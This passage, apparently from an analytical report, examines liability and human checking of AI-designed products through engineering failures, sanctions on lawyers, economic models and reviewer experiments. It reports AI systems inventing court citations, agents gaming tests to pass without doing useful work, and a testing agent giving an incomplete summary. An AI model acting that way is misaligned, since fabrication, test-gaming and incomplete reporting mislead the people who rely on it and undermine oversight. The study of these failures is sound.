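Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform with a concrete base designed to stand on the seabed. On 23 August 1991, Norwegian Contractors was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger for a pressure test when a wall cracked. The base sank in about 18 minutes. All 22 people on board got off uninjured, according to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum.

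The base consisted of 24 tall concrete cells. Small triangular gaps between them were open at the top and filled with water, which pressed hard on their walls. The designers divided the structure into 23,000 pieces for a finite-element analysis. Shear forces make one part of a wall slide past the next. In the area that failed, the analysis put these forces at only 53 percent of their correct values, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991), which summarizes the findings of Statoil, the company in charge of the gas field.

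A second error made the first one worse. The design rules overestimated how much shear the wall could withstand, according to *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000). The paper expresses the wall's strength as the depth of water whose pressure would break it.

| Measure of the wall's strength | Depth of water |
|---|---|
| Where the wall broke | About 65 metres |
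| What it had to withstand safely | 70 metres |
| What it needed for a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 metres |
| Where the design rules predicted it would break | 120 metres |

If certain steel bars inside the wall had been about half a metre longer, the first figure would have been roughly 20 metres higher, and the base would probably have survived the test, though without the intended safety margin.

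The engineers checked some results by hand, but the software had selected the places to check. It underestimated the force on the ends of these walls and overestimated their strength, so it did not identify them as critical. An engineer who investigates only the concerns in an AI agent's summary can likewise miss a flaw that the agent did not identify.

Formal quality procedures did not catch the errors either. Statoil found that the computer results had received few independent evaluations. Collins and colleagues recommend simple hand calculations for even the most complex structures. The replacement base shows that this was feasible. Engineers designed it with pre-computer methods because finding every flaw in the software would have taken too long, and lost gas production was worth perhaps $1 million a day. They had finished the design and most of the construction by the time new computer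 results arrived.

Ivar (1997) also called for commercial software to warn users automatically about possible errors. The paper came from SINTEF, a research institute that had advised Statoil's investigators. Under this proposal, the software's maker would take on part of the checking. A design agent could similarly warn users that it had not tested a design for fatigue.

Collins and colleagues put the total loss at about $700 million. According to Lindberg, insurers paid 2.3 billion Norwegian kroner to the companies that held rights to the gas field. The insurers and two owners without outside insurance then claimed against Norwegian Contractors and its parent company, Aker, which settled for 340 million kroner without admitting liability. The settlement was about 15 percent of what the insurers had paid, so they bore most of the insured loss. Aker also paid 45 million of the 211 million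 kroner that the owners had demanded for delays.

Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, disputes that there was an error. Wackers interviewed the engineers and argues that they followed accepted standards and improved the design as well as they could. A professor told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have noticed the wrong numbers, but Wackers thinks this is true only for someone who already knows which wall broke.

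This is a useful warning about hindsight. An investigator starts with the cracked wall and works back to the numbers that explain it, whereas the designers had thousands of locations to consider and no reason to single out that one. But Wackers goes too far in concluding that there was no error. The calculated forces were about half of the correct ones, which is an error whether or not anyone could easily have noticed it. The problem of hindsight is a reason to doubt that the engineers were careless, but much less of a reason to doubt that an independent calculation would have helped.

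Wackers also found that the legal dispute had slowed learning from the accident. SINTEF's technical reports stayed confidential until the dispute ended, which Wackers dates to 1997 and Lindberg to 1996. Until then, Statoil had to approve early articles in engineering journals, and company lawyers watched for anything that might look like an admission. The dispute is a precedent for Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages AI developers from disclosing risks, although the companies did investigate the accident, because they needed to know what had gone wrong before they could build another base.

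### A 3D-printed part in a light aircraft

On 18 March 2025, a home-built Cozy Mk IV aircraft lost engine power as it was about to land at Gloucestershire Airport in England. It came down short of the runway and hit an antenna. The pilot had minor injuries, and the plane was destroyed. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2026) found that a 3D-printed plastic elbow that carried air to the engine had softened in the heat and collapsed.

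A previous owner had bought the printed plastic elbow at an American air show and understood from the seller that the plastic would not soften below 105°C. The aircraft's plans called for a fibreglass elbow whose resin softened at 84°C, so the printed one seemed safer. Investigators tested two samples of its plastic, which softened at about 53 and 54°C. The printed elbow also lacked a short aluminium tube that helped the original design keep its shape.

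Testing a sample before the first flight would have exposed the problem. The Light Aircraft Association had approved the owner's changes to the fuel system in 2022, but its engineers never assessed the elbow because the owner's parts list omitted it. The modified system ran for 37 hours before the accident.

The AAIB did not report who paid for the damage. It investigates only to prevent accidents and considers it inappropriate to use its reports to determine liability. Separating investigation from liability should make it easier to publish findings quickly than it was after Sleipner.

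The AAIB mentioned no use of AI in the elbow's design, so this case shows only how a part can reach an engine without validation. It is unclear whether an AI-made physical design has yet led to a lawsuit or an accident inquiry. An account of AI lawsuits by the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin suggests that such claims are rare so far. They could also be hard to recognise, because an investigator may have no reason to ask what software was used to design a broken part, and a company that settles quickly may never have to disclose it.

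### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have often dealt with professionals who approved AI output without checking it. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and some lawyers have cited these in court filings, even though they could have looked up each case in a legal database within minutes.

The penalties vary widely:

- A Florida appeals court found at least 46 AI inventions in one lawyer's filings. It fined the lawyer and referred the matter to the state bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.
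- A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
- In Ontario, a lawyer had to pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs. An expert called this the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

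In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, a local lawyer, had received the document at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Missouri was harsher on Gillum, whose seal made him answerable for everything. The Delaware judge instead penalized the people who had left too little time for a check, and the same approach could make the bike maker's managers liable if they rushed a reviewer.

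Such cases have continued despite the penalties. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal after ChatGPT generated false police testimony, and The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes the case as the latest in a growing number. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of such cases listed several hundred by the end of 2025.

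A count of known cases can't establish that sanctions don't deter anyone. That count is *C* = *N* × *r* × *d*, where *N* is the number of filings that lawyers prepare with AI, *r* is the share that contain an invented citation, and *d* is the chance that somebody notices the citation and the case enters the database. If sanctions work, *r* should fall, but the database gives only *C*.

Suppose lawyers prepare 1 million filings with AI in one year and 4 million the next, while the number of known cases doubles from 500 to 1,000. If courts detect half of the bad filings in both years, the share of bad filings has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If detection drops from one-half to one-eighth because judges are overwhelmed, the share has risen to 1 in 500. The number of known cases therefore can't show whether the share rose or fell. Even a proven fall might be due to better AI models rather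 than the fines. It would be more convincing to check random samples of filings from similar courts, before and after some of them introduced tougher penalties.

The lawyers' cases show that professionals sometimes skip a check even when it is easy and their duty requires it. Engineers may be harder to deter, because an opposing lawyer has a strong reason to read every citation, while nobody is paid to look for the weak spot in a bicycle bracket after it goes on sale.

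### Missing successes

Investigations of collapsed structures have a similar gap, because investigators rarely study the sound ones. Suppose nine out of ten collapsed roofs had never had an outside review. If the same were true of sound roofs, the figure would not show that reviews make any difference. When a review works, an engineer notices a weak joint and corrects the drawing, and there is no accident to investigate.

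Bad designs that happen to survive are also missing from a record of failures. The Hyatt's third walkway hung separately and did not fall, but its connections also violated the building code, and the Missouri court noted a "high probability" that it would have failed during the building's life. If the other two had not collapsed, it might have stayed in use for years and looked like a success.

The firms behind the Hartford roof, the Hyatt walkways and Sleipner A all risked expensive claims if their designs failed, but that risk did not lead to an adequate check in any of the three cases. It may have done so on hundreds of other projects. Accident reports cannot show how many, so it is hard to judge how well the risk of liability encourages checking.

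## Economic models of who should be liable

To study whether liability encourages checking, economists start from incentives rather than accidents. They assume that everyone weighs costs against benefits, then predict who would check a design under each liability rule. These predictions are about rational people and depend heavily on the economists' assumptions about the check.

### When two companies can prevent the same accident

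The basic theory is much older than AI design. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, begins with accidents that only one party can prevent. In these cases, a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will spend on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. That level of spending is also best for society.

When both the manufacturer and the user can prevent an accident, the user has no financial reason to be careful if the manufacturer always pays in full. The usual remedy is to compensate users only if they took reasonable care, which gives both sides a financial reason to prevent accidents.

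The same problem arises when two companies contribute to an injury. In an invented example, a model developer could make its agent run a fatigue check by default, and a bike maker could test the finished bracket in a workshop. Each precaution costs $600 per design. The chance of a $100,000 injury is 3 percent with neither precaution, 2 percent with one and 1 percent with both. Both are worth taking because each reduces expected harm by $1,000.

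- If the two companies always split the damages equally, each saves only $500 by taking its own precaution, so neither spends the $600.
- If a company pays only when it was careless, the result changes. Suppose the bike maker tests the bracket and the developer leaves out the default check. The developer is then the only careless company and faces the full $2,000 of expected harm, so it would rather spend the $600. The bike maker would reason in the same way.

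Shavell shows that this holds generally for companies that act independently. Splitting the damages weakens both companies' incentives, while under a negligence rule each risks having to pay all of them. But nobody compensates the rider in the remaining 1 percent of cases, in which both companies were careful. The companies could also agree on the right precautions themselves, but a contract that caps the developer's liability at a year's fees doesn't do that.

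A negligence rule also works only for precautions that a court can observe. A court would struggle to establish how often a driver looked in the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example, or how closely an engineer read an agent's summary. Strict liability gives a company a reason to take such precautions, because it pays for the harm whether or not anyone can prove inattention. Shavell also finds that when courts sometimes misjudge how careful a company was, companies tend to take more care than the law requires, to reduce the risk of being wrongly found negligent. In a design office, some of that extra effort would probably go into paperwork.

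### One recommendation and one decision

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a case in which an AI system recommends something and a person, called the operator, decides whether to trust it. Examples of operators include lawyers, doctors and bridge engineers. In the bracket case, the operator is the bike maker, if one treats the company and its engineer as a single person.

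The model has four steps:

1. A project is dangerous with probability *q*. Going ahead earns the operator *V*, but a dangerous project causes harm *H* to other people, and *H* is larger than *V*. The operator also suffers a personal cost *d*, such as a damaged reputation, no matter who pays for the harm.
2. The AI recommends for or against the project. With probability *p* the AI is reliable and the recommendation is correct. Otherwise the recommendation is no better than a coin toss.
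3. After a favorable recommendation, the operator can pay *k* to check it. If the output is unreliable, the check reveals this with probability *m*. The check never raises a false alarm.
4. The operator goes ahead or stops.

A check that finds a problem doesn't show that the project is dangerous. It shows only that the recommendation is worthless, which puts the danger back at *q*. An operator who is liable then stops if the expected loss, *q*(*H* + *d*), is greater than *V*. Before subtracting its cost, the check is therefore worth the chance that it exposes an unreliable output, multiplied by the loss that stopping avoids:

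*m*(1 − *p*) / [(1 − *q*)(1 + *p*) + *q*(1 − *p*)] × [*q*(*H* + *d*) − *V*]

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Let *V* = 2, *H* = 10, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.6 and *d* = 0. Each unit is worth $10,000, so the harm equals the rider's $100,000. Stopping a project with a worthless recommendation avoids an expected loss of 3 but gives up a gain of 2, for a net saving of 1.

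- At *p* = 0.8, the check exposes an unreliable output with probability 0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 1.32, or about 0.09. The check is worth about 0.09, or $910.
- At *p* = 0.95, the probability is 0.6 × 0.05 ÷ 1.38, or about 0.02. The check is worth about 0.02, or $220.

If a check costs $500, a liable operator checks the weaker AI but not the better one. Better AI therefore reduces the incentive to check, even for an operator who must pay for every injury.

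With these numbers, the operator stops checking when *p* reaches about 0.89. At that point, the share of favorable recommendations that end in harm jumps from 1 percent to 2.5 percent, because nobody is catching the errors any more. It falls back to 1 percent only when the AI's reliability reaches about 0.95.

In the model, this is not a mistake, because the extra harm at the switching point equals what the operator saves. That harm, which could include a rider's broken leg, averages $1,500 per recommendation. The operator saves the same amount by skipping checks and continuing projects that a check would have stopped.

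If the developer has to pay for the harm, stopping saves the operator only its own expected reputational loss, *qd*, and still costs it *V*. With *d* = 0, the operator never checks. Checking could be worthwhile only if *d* exceeded *V*/*q*, or about 6.7, which means a reputational loss of about $67,000 in a case with $100,000 of harm.

### Why the developer should sometimes pay

De Chiara and colleagues find that making the operator liable always leads to the right amount of checking for an AI of given reliability. Operator liability would be enough if reliability were fixed, but the developer can improve it, and customers can't see by how much. A developer that isn't liable therefore can't charge more for an improvement, and in the model it only adopts freely available advances.

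A liable developer invests in reliability because doing so reduces the damages it expects to pay. In the illustration, each extra percentage point of reliability saves it about $150 if operators don't check its outputs, but only $60 if they check and catch 60 percent of the unreliable ones. Operators who are good at finding errors can therefore reduce the developer's incentive to prevent them.

The best rule therefore depends on how reliable the AI already is. Operator liability can be better only in a middle range, where the AI is reliable enough to use but still worth checking. Above some level, developer liability is better because further investment by the developer is worth more than the checks it replaces. In the paper's numerical example, which uses different values, developer liability becomes better at a baseline reliability of about 0.65. A liable operator would continue checking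 until about 0.89, so lawmakers who wait for operators to stop checking before switching to developer liability would switch too late.

Developer liability can also make operators too cautious. An operator with a valuable reputation to protect may foresee that it won't check the AI's work if someone else pays the damages. It then avoids the AI altogether, even where using it and checking its work would have been worthwhile.

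Splitting the damages between the operator and the developer doesn't remove the trade-off. De Chiara and colleagues note that a larger share for the operator improves checking but reduces the developer's investment. The effect on checking can be abrupt. In the illustration, an operator that bears half of the harm never checks, because its expected loss from a worthless recommendation is 1.5 and the project earns 2. A check has no value to the operator unless it bears more than two-thirds of the harm.

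If customers could observe the AI's true reliability, developers could charge for better systems, and operator liability would produce the right levels of investment and checking. This is the best theoretical argument for the RISE Act, which offers developers immunity in return for disclosure. But the argument holds only if customers can learn from the disclosures how reliable the system is for the job at hand.

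### Liability that depends on the check

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the operator pays for the harm unless it checked the recommendation, in which case the developer pays. This rule gives operators a strong reason to check, but its effect on safety depends on what a court can find out later.

The table continues the illustration with *d* = 0. The values are before subtracting the cost of the check.

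| Rule | Value of a check to the operator at *p* = 0.8 | At *p* = 0.95 | What the operator does if the check finds a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator liable | $910 | $220 | Stops |
| Developer liable | $0 | $0 | It never checks |
| Conditional, and the court can see what the check found | $2,730 | $650 | Stops |
| Conditional, and the court can see only that a check took place | $4,550 | $1,090 | Goes ahead anyway |

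When the court can see the findings, the operator checks more than it should, because a check also transfers liability to the developer. At *p* = 0.95, the operator would pay up to $650 for a check worth only $220 to all parties combined. That waste may be acceptable if the alternative is no checking.

The outcome in the last row is much worse. The operator has a stronger incentive to check than in any other row but no reason to act on the result, because checking alone gives it immunity. The rate of harm is therefore the same as if nobody had checked. If a court accepted a signature after ten minutes as proof of a check, the conditional rule would reward the bike maker for collecting signatures.

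*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a similar rule for robots with a human operator. A careless operator pays for the accident, and if neither the operator nor the victim was careless, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. One advantage of this rule is that it gives the manufacturer a reason to build in recording equipment, which can prove what the operator did. Similarly, the developer of a design agent might log how long the engineer had the drawing open and whether anyone ran a fatigue simulation.

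Such a log would help a court tell a real check from a formality, at least when the review lasted only ten minutes. It couldn't show whether an engineer who had the file open for two hours was examining the bracket. The company providing the log would also save money whenever the log made its customer look careless.

Guerra and colleagues find that operators who take enough care will use their robots too much, because the manufacturer pays for the remaining accidents. They suggest a per-use fee that reflects the risk. A developer could likewise charge more for each load-bearing part that its AI agent designs than for each decorative one.

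All these rules assume that somebody is there to check. Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers roads without human drivers. He concludes that ordinary strict liability for manufacturers would tend to leave accident risks where they would be with no liability, and that manufacturers should pay damages to the state rather than to victims. Guerra and colleagues object that injured people would then have little reason to sue. Cars that meet on a road differ in many ways from a product and its user, so Shavell's result may not carry over to products that an AI system designs without human review.

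### Defendants who cannot pay

De Chiara and colleagues assume in their model that both the developer and the operator can pay for all the harm, and they acknowledge that the best rule would change if either could not.

In the illustration, the incentive to check shrinks much faster than the company's ability to pay. Suppose a liable bike maker has only $70,000, so an injured rider can't collect the last $30,000. For the company, a worthless recommendation now brings an expected loss of $21,000 against a gain of $20,000. At *p* = 0.8, this 30 percent cut in its ability to pay lowers the value of a check by 90 percent, from $910 to about $90. If the company has less than about $67,000, it has no incentive to check.

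Shavell finds that negligence rules work better in this situation, because a company that takes care is not liable at all. The conditional rule has the same advantage. If the court can see what the check found, a check is still worth about $1,360 to the company with $70,000.

An individual engineer is even less likely to have enough money to pay damages. Shavell's main remedy is to make someone with more money and some control pay as well, as the law already does with employers. He also describes gatekeepers, such as an architect who must certify that a hotel would survive an earthquake and can stop the project by refusing. An engineer who seals drawings has a similar power, but an employee whose manager can ask a colleague to approve the bracket does not.

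Insurance ensures that claims are paid, but it can weaken a company's incentive to check its products. In the illustration, an insurer that covers 80 percent of every claim leaves the bike maker with a loss of at most $20,000. If the insurer can't see whether the company tests its parts, the company stops checking. If the insurer can see the tests and lowers the premium accordingly, the incentive is fully restored. Shavell adds that insurers who can't observe care will usually offer only partial cover, so that the customer still bears part of the loss.

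For the same reason, he is cautious about compulsory insurance, which helps when insurers can observe precautions but may make matters worse when they can't. The recent AI exclusions leave policyholders with the whole loss, which gives them more reason to check, but only if they have the money to pay.

### What a check can find

In the model, a check can reveal only that the AI was unreliable. In the illustration, a liable operator therefore never checks a favorable recommendation if *q* is 0.2 or less, because it would go ahead even after learning that the recommendation was worthless.

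A fatigue test is more informative because it can show that the bracket itself will crack. Suppose the test finds 60 percent of dangerous brackets and never rejects a sound one. Each dangerous bracket it finds avoids $100,000 of harm but forgoes a $20,000 gain. The test is worth about $2,180 at *p* = 0.8 and $520 at *p* = 0.95, more than twice the value of the model's check, and it has some value at any *q*. It still loses about three-quarters of its value as the AI improves, so the main lesson still holds.

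Cheaper checks would offset this. If the cost of the model's check fell from $500 to $50, a liable operator would keep checking until *p* reached about 0.99 instead of 0.89. A cheaper check might help a bike maker with no fatigue software more than a change in the law would.

The model also treats *m* as fixed, although a checker that shares the designer's blind spots will catch fewer errors. Suppose the bike maker believes its second AI system catches 60 percent of unreliable outputs, but it really catches 30 percent. At *p* = 0.8, the check is worth half as much as the company thinks. After a clean result, the company believes the danger is 2 percent when it is about 3.3 percent.

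If the errors that remain in a better AI are the ones that checkers also tend to miss, *m* falls as *p* rises, and checking becomes less worthwhile because there are fewer errors to find and checkers catch a smaller share of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling the volume of AI output, gives some support for this, noting that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. It also argues that handing the check to another AI system only postpones the problem, because a person accountable for the result must then verify the AI's verification.

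### The engineer's own choice

De Chiara and colleagues treat the operator as one person, but a company pays the damages and an employee does the checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the two separately. A worker can do a job by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the system without checking. The worker chooses the option that is best for them, which may not be best for the employer.

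A delegated job succeeds if the AI gets it right, or if the worker notices the AI's error and then does the job properly. In the paper's main example, the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent. If the worker notices half of the AI's errors, the two together succeed 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 78 percent of the time, which is better than either alone. If the worker notices only a fifth, they succeed 70 percent of the time, which is worse than the worker doing every job by hand. Delegation breaks even when the worker notices about 38 percent of the AI's errors.

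In the model, a small change in workers' skill or in the AI can make them switch abruptly from one way of working to another, such as from careful to careless. In the example, a worker values success at 8 and failure at −6. One such worker can't spot the AI's errors, and doing the job by hand would take effort that the worker values at −1.

| | Worker's payoff | Jobs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 3.5 | 75% |
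| Unchecked AI that is right 65% of the time | 3.1 | 65% |
| Unchecked AI that is right 70% of the time | 3.8 | 70% |

With the weaker AI, this worker does the job by hand. When the employer buys the better AI, the worker switches to it, and the success rate falls from 75 to 70 percent. Nobody in the model is overconfident or misinformed. The worker switches because it saves effort, and the employer bears most of the cost of the extra failures.

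This result is more worrying than De Chiara and colleagues' result. In their model, a liable operator stops checking only when checking is no longer worthwhile for society as a whole. Here the better AI makes the employer worse off, and making the employer pay for every injury wouldn't by itself change what the worker does. To influence an engineer, the employer's liability has to affect the engineer's pay, deadlines or risk of dismissal.

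Huang and colleagues also assume that a worker has limited time and attention for each job. Some workers who would have done the job by hand then can't, so they use AI without checking its work. An engineer with forty designs waiting may be in that position, and a larger penalty for mistakes wouldn't give the engineer more time.

They then test several remedies. Giving workers a larger share of the benefit from success helps in some cases and backfires in others. Paying them to check works more consistently, because more of them check and AI makes the results worse in a narrower range of cases. But the employer has to observe the checking, and a manager who sees only signatures, like a court, can't tell whether it happened.

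*Flow-by-Flow* reports a related result by Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is plausible. Suppose a proper review takes effort that an engineer values at $100, and the company discovers a skipped review only when the design turns out to be wrong. If one design in 20 is wrong, the engineer must stand to lose at least $2,000 for the review to be worthwhile. If one in 200 is wrong, that rises to $20,000. When the penalty is losing the job, the job must pay very well for the loss to be that large.

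Even a careful reviewer can run out of time. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications an agency receives while better screening halves its error rate, so the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

Like De Chiara and colleagues, Huang and colleagues assume an independence that may not exist. In Huang and colleagues' model, once a worker notices an error, the chance of redoing the job correctly doesn't depend on what the AI produced. But an engineer who has already seen the agent's bracket may just make it a little thicker and test it under the same single load.

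### Whether companies check too little

Economists don't all agree that companies left to themselves will check AI-designed products too little. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that they will, because each company pays the full cost of its checks while others share the benefits, such as new testing tools and knowledge of how AI systems fail. In the extreme case, every company waits for the others and nobody checks. Strict liability, compulsory insurance and required audit trails would all make companies willing to spend more on checks.

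This argument is convincing for general knowledge. If one bike maker discovers that a popular agent leaves out fatigue, every other customer of that agent benefits. The argument is less convincing for testing a particular bracket, since the company that sells it and the people who ride on it get most of the benefit. The call for compulsory insurance also depends on Shavell's condition that insurers can see whether their customers check.

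*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models companies whose AI agents may pursue a high score instead of doing useful work, for example by writing code that passes the tests without doing what the company needs. The companies can pay for verification, such as hidden tests. In the model, if the agents create no shared risk, companies buy slightly too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would leave society better off. If there is a shared risk, verification also makes losses less likely, which strengthens the case for more of it.

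The paper finds a clearer gain when companies move a little of their budget from AI capacity to verification. If there is a common risk, this makes society better off even in cases where adding verification on top of the existing capacity would not. A bike maker that did this would let the agent design fewer parts and test each one more thoroughly.

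## Experiments with reviewers and mock jurors

Economic models of checking assume that people respond to rewards and penalties in predictable ways. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption by giving people AI suggestions, some of them wrong, and counting the errors they catch. Others have had ordinary people act as mock jurors, who read about an invented lawsuit and decide who is to blame after a professional misses something. Most of these experiments concern documents, images or medical scans, so their results apply to the bike maker's engineer only by analogy.

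### Ten tables of emissions data

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure said to be correct "according to the AI", and had to accept or reject that figure. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

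The experiment also varied three conditions at random. Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. Half saw three wrong figures at the start, while the others saw three correct ones. Half could win a bonus of £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10 percent.

The bonus made no meaningful difference. It averaged 7.5 pence per person, on top of a fixed £1.95, and Beck and colleagues suspect it was too small or seemed out of reach. The threat of a lawsuit is also a remote incentive for a reviewing engineer.

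Extra work had a clearer effect. Participants who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. That difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. The accuracy score counts a missed error and a false alarm equally, which would be a poor way to judge bracket reviews, because approving a weak bracket can break someone's leg while rejecting a sound one wastes some engineering time. A company that makes engineers redesign every part they reject gives them a reason to approve. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group find the errors and another correct them.

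The type of error mattered most. Participants caught 82 percent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77 percent of those where the figure came from the wrong place in the table. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the rules on what counts as a company's emissions. The bracket has this last kind of flaw, so a reviewer who only looked for wrong numbers would miss it. Engineers know far more about metal than these participants knew about emissions, so the 31 percent figure doesn't predict how engineers would do. But the results suggest that people asked to "check the output" mostly catch careless mistakes.

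The time participants spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy, although slower participants did somewhat better once the researchers controlled for other factors. The hours recorded in a review log are therefore weak evidence of a good review.

People who disliked AI and automation caught more errors than people who liked them. A separate survey a week earlier had measured these attitudes, but only 1,230 of the participants took it. A company that has its most enthusiastic AI users review an agent's designs may be picking the people least likely to notice the agent's mistakes.

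Because the experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, it can't show how many of the missed errors came from automation bias and how many from the difficulty of the task.

### Paying people to work without the AI

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model in which a perfectly rational person relies on AI too much. Let *a* be the chance that the AI's answer is right and *h* the chance that the person would be right working alone. Let *e* be the cost of the person's effort, and *S* the difference to that person between being right and being wrong. The person then accepts the AI's answer whenever

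*a* ≥ *h* − *e*/*S*

Suppose a proper analysis of a bracket takes effort that the engineer values at $100, and being right rather than wrong is worth $2,000. The last term is then 0.05, so the engineer accepts the agent's design unless the analysis would raise the chance of being right by more than 5 percentage points. If being right is worth only $500, the threshold rises to 20 points. An engineer who would be right 95 percent of the time would then accept the work of an agent that is right 80 percent of the time.

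A bonus paid only for the right answer closes this gap if it equals *e*/*h*. If the effort costs an engineer $100 and she is right 80 percent of the time, the bonus must be $125, so that she earns $100 on average.

Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and confidence level, then either accepted the answer or chose a category themselves. They worked in three groups of 60, each with a different payment scheme but the same maximum payout.

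| Payment for a correct answer | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Correct overall | Correct on pictures where people tend to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pence, however the person got it | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3 pence, plus 3 for solving it alone | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 pence, plus 6 for solving it alone when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses clearly reduced people's reliance on the AI, though probably by less than the table implies. The averages give more weight to participants whose behavior varied less, so those who almost never accepted the AI's answer count too heavily. Under the fixed bonus, the paper reports acceptance rates of 15 to 30 percent depending on the type of picture, so the true average can hardly be 13 percent.

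The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The paper reports the overall differences as statistically significant, but each is only about one percentage point. With 60 people per group, an ordinary test would not distinguish differences that small from chance. The larger gain from the targeted bonus, on pictures where people tend to beat the AI, is more promising but needs a bigger study.

The targeted bonus also slowed people down, to an average of 23.6 finished pictures from 25.4 under the ordinary scheme. Multiplying by the accuracy rates gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person instead of 16.3. An engineer with forty designs to review would face the same problem, and a manager who counted finished reviews would see only the slowdown.

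The fixed bonus also led some participants to choose to solve a picture "alone" and then enter the answer the AI had just shown them. The rate of such matching answers was 45.4 percent under the fixed bonus and 17.3 percent without one. Part of that increase must be honest agreement, since people who classify more pictures themselves will match the AI more often. But several participants said they had chosen "alone" and copied the AI's answer for the money. A company that paid engineers for every "independent review" could expect some of them to copy the agent's conclusion into the review form.

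Bonuses are more likely to work where effort improves the result. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research on online workers in which bonuses raised quality only on such tasks. A bonus can lead an engineer to run a fatigue simulation, but only if the engineer already realizes that fatigue matters.

### Experts, students and software testers

The participants in both experiments were online workers with no particular expertise and little at stake. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suspect that such samples explain much of the automation bias that researchers have found. They counted nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without, and all four had tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work. When experts doing realistic tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker.

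That is encouraging for engineers but not conclusive. The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so the exact counts are unreliable. The studies also differed in difficulty, and most of those that found the bias had asked people to predict something uncertain, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts may also be more careful in an experiment than at the end of an ordinary working day.

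Accountability can also help. In 2000 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues reported an experiment in which people used an automated aid in a simulated flying task. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation errors. The experiment is old and involved a very different kind of machine, but it suggests that what people have to answer for affects how many errors they make. An engineer who answers only for finishing reviews on time doesn't have that incentive to look for errors.

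One experiment did involve the design of physical products. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025) studied 156 students, of whom 29 were drone hobbyists and 127 were taking an engineering design course. The students looked at sets of two, eight and sixteen AI-generated drones and chose the best in each set for a job such as monitoring wildfires. They saw a three-dimensional picture of each drone, its performance figures, or both.

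They chose best when they saw only the numbers, and adding pictures generally made their choices worse. They also preferred conventional, symmetrical drones. This preference might make engineers suspicious of the strange shapes that AI agents often produce, but it would not protect the rider, because the weak bracket is only a trimmed version of the old one and looks normal.

The scoring limits what the experiment can show about safety. Xu and colleagues calculated the best drone from hover time, cost and two measures of lift. A student who rejected that drone because its arms looked too thin for a strong wind would have been marked wrong, even if the worry was justified. The experiment measured how well students chose among designs and did not ask them to find a hidden defect.

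Software testing would be a good setting for studying defects because researchers can plant a bug and see who finds it. Enoiu (2026) proposes such studies in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* but has not yet run one. The paper lists twelve ways engineers might trust a testing agent too much, such as accepting its choice of what to test, accepting its expected results, or assuming it will ask for help when it needs it.

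In Enoiu's example, the requirements for an industrial control system change. One agent rewrites the tests and passes part of the job to a second agent, which tests the inputs only in simple cases and reports no failures. The summary the engineer receives leaves out an important untested scenario. The bracket agent's summary had the same kind of gap. Enoiu acknowledges that without case studies the list is a matter of interpretation. It is still a useful checklist for a reviewer, since most of the twelve mistakes are possible even when every number in the agent's report is correct.

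### Missed brain bleeds

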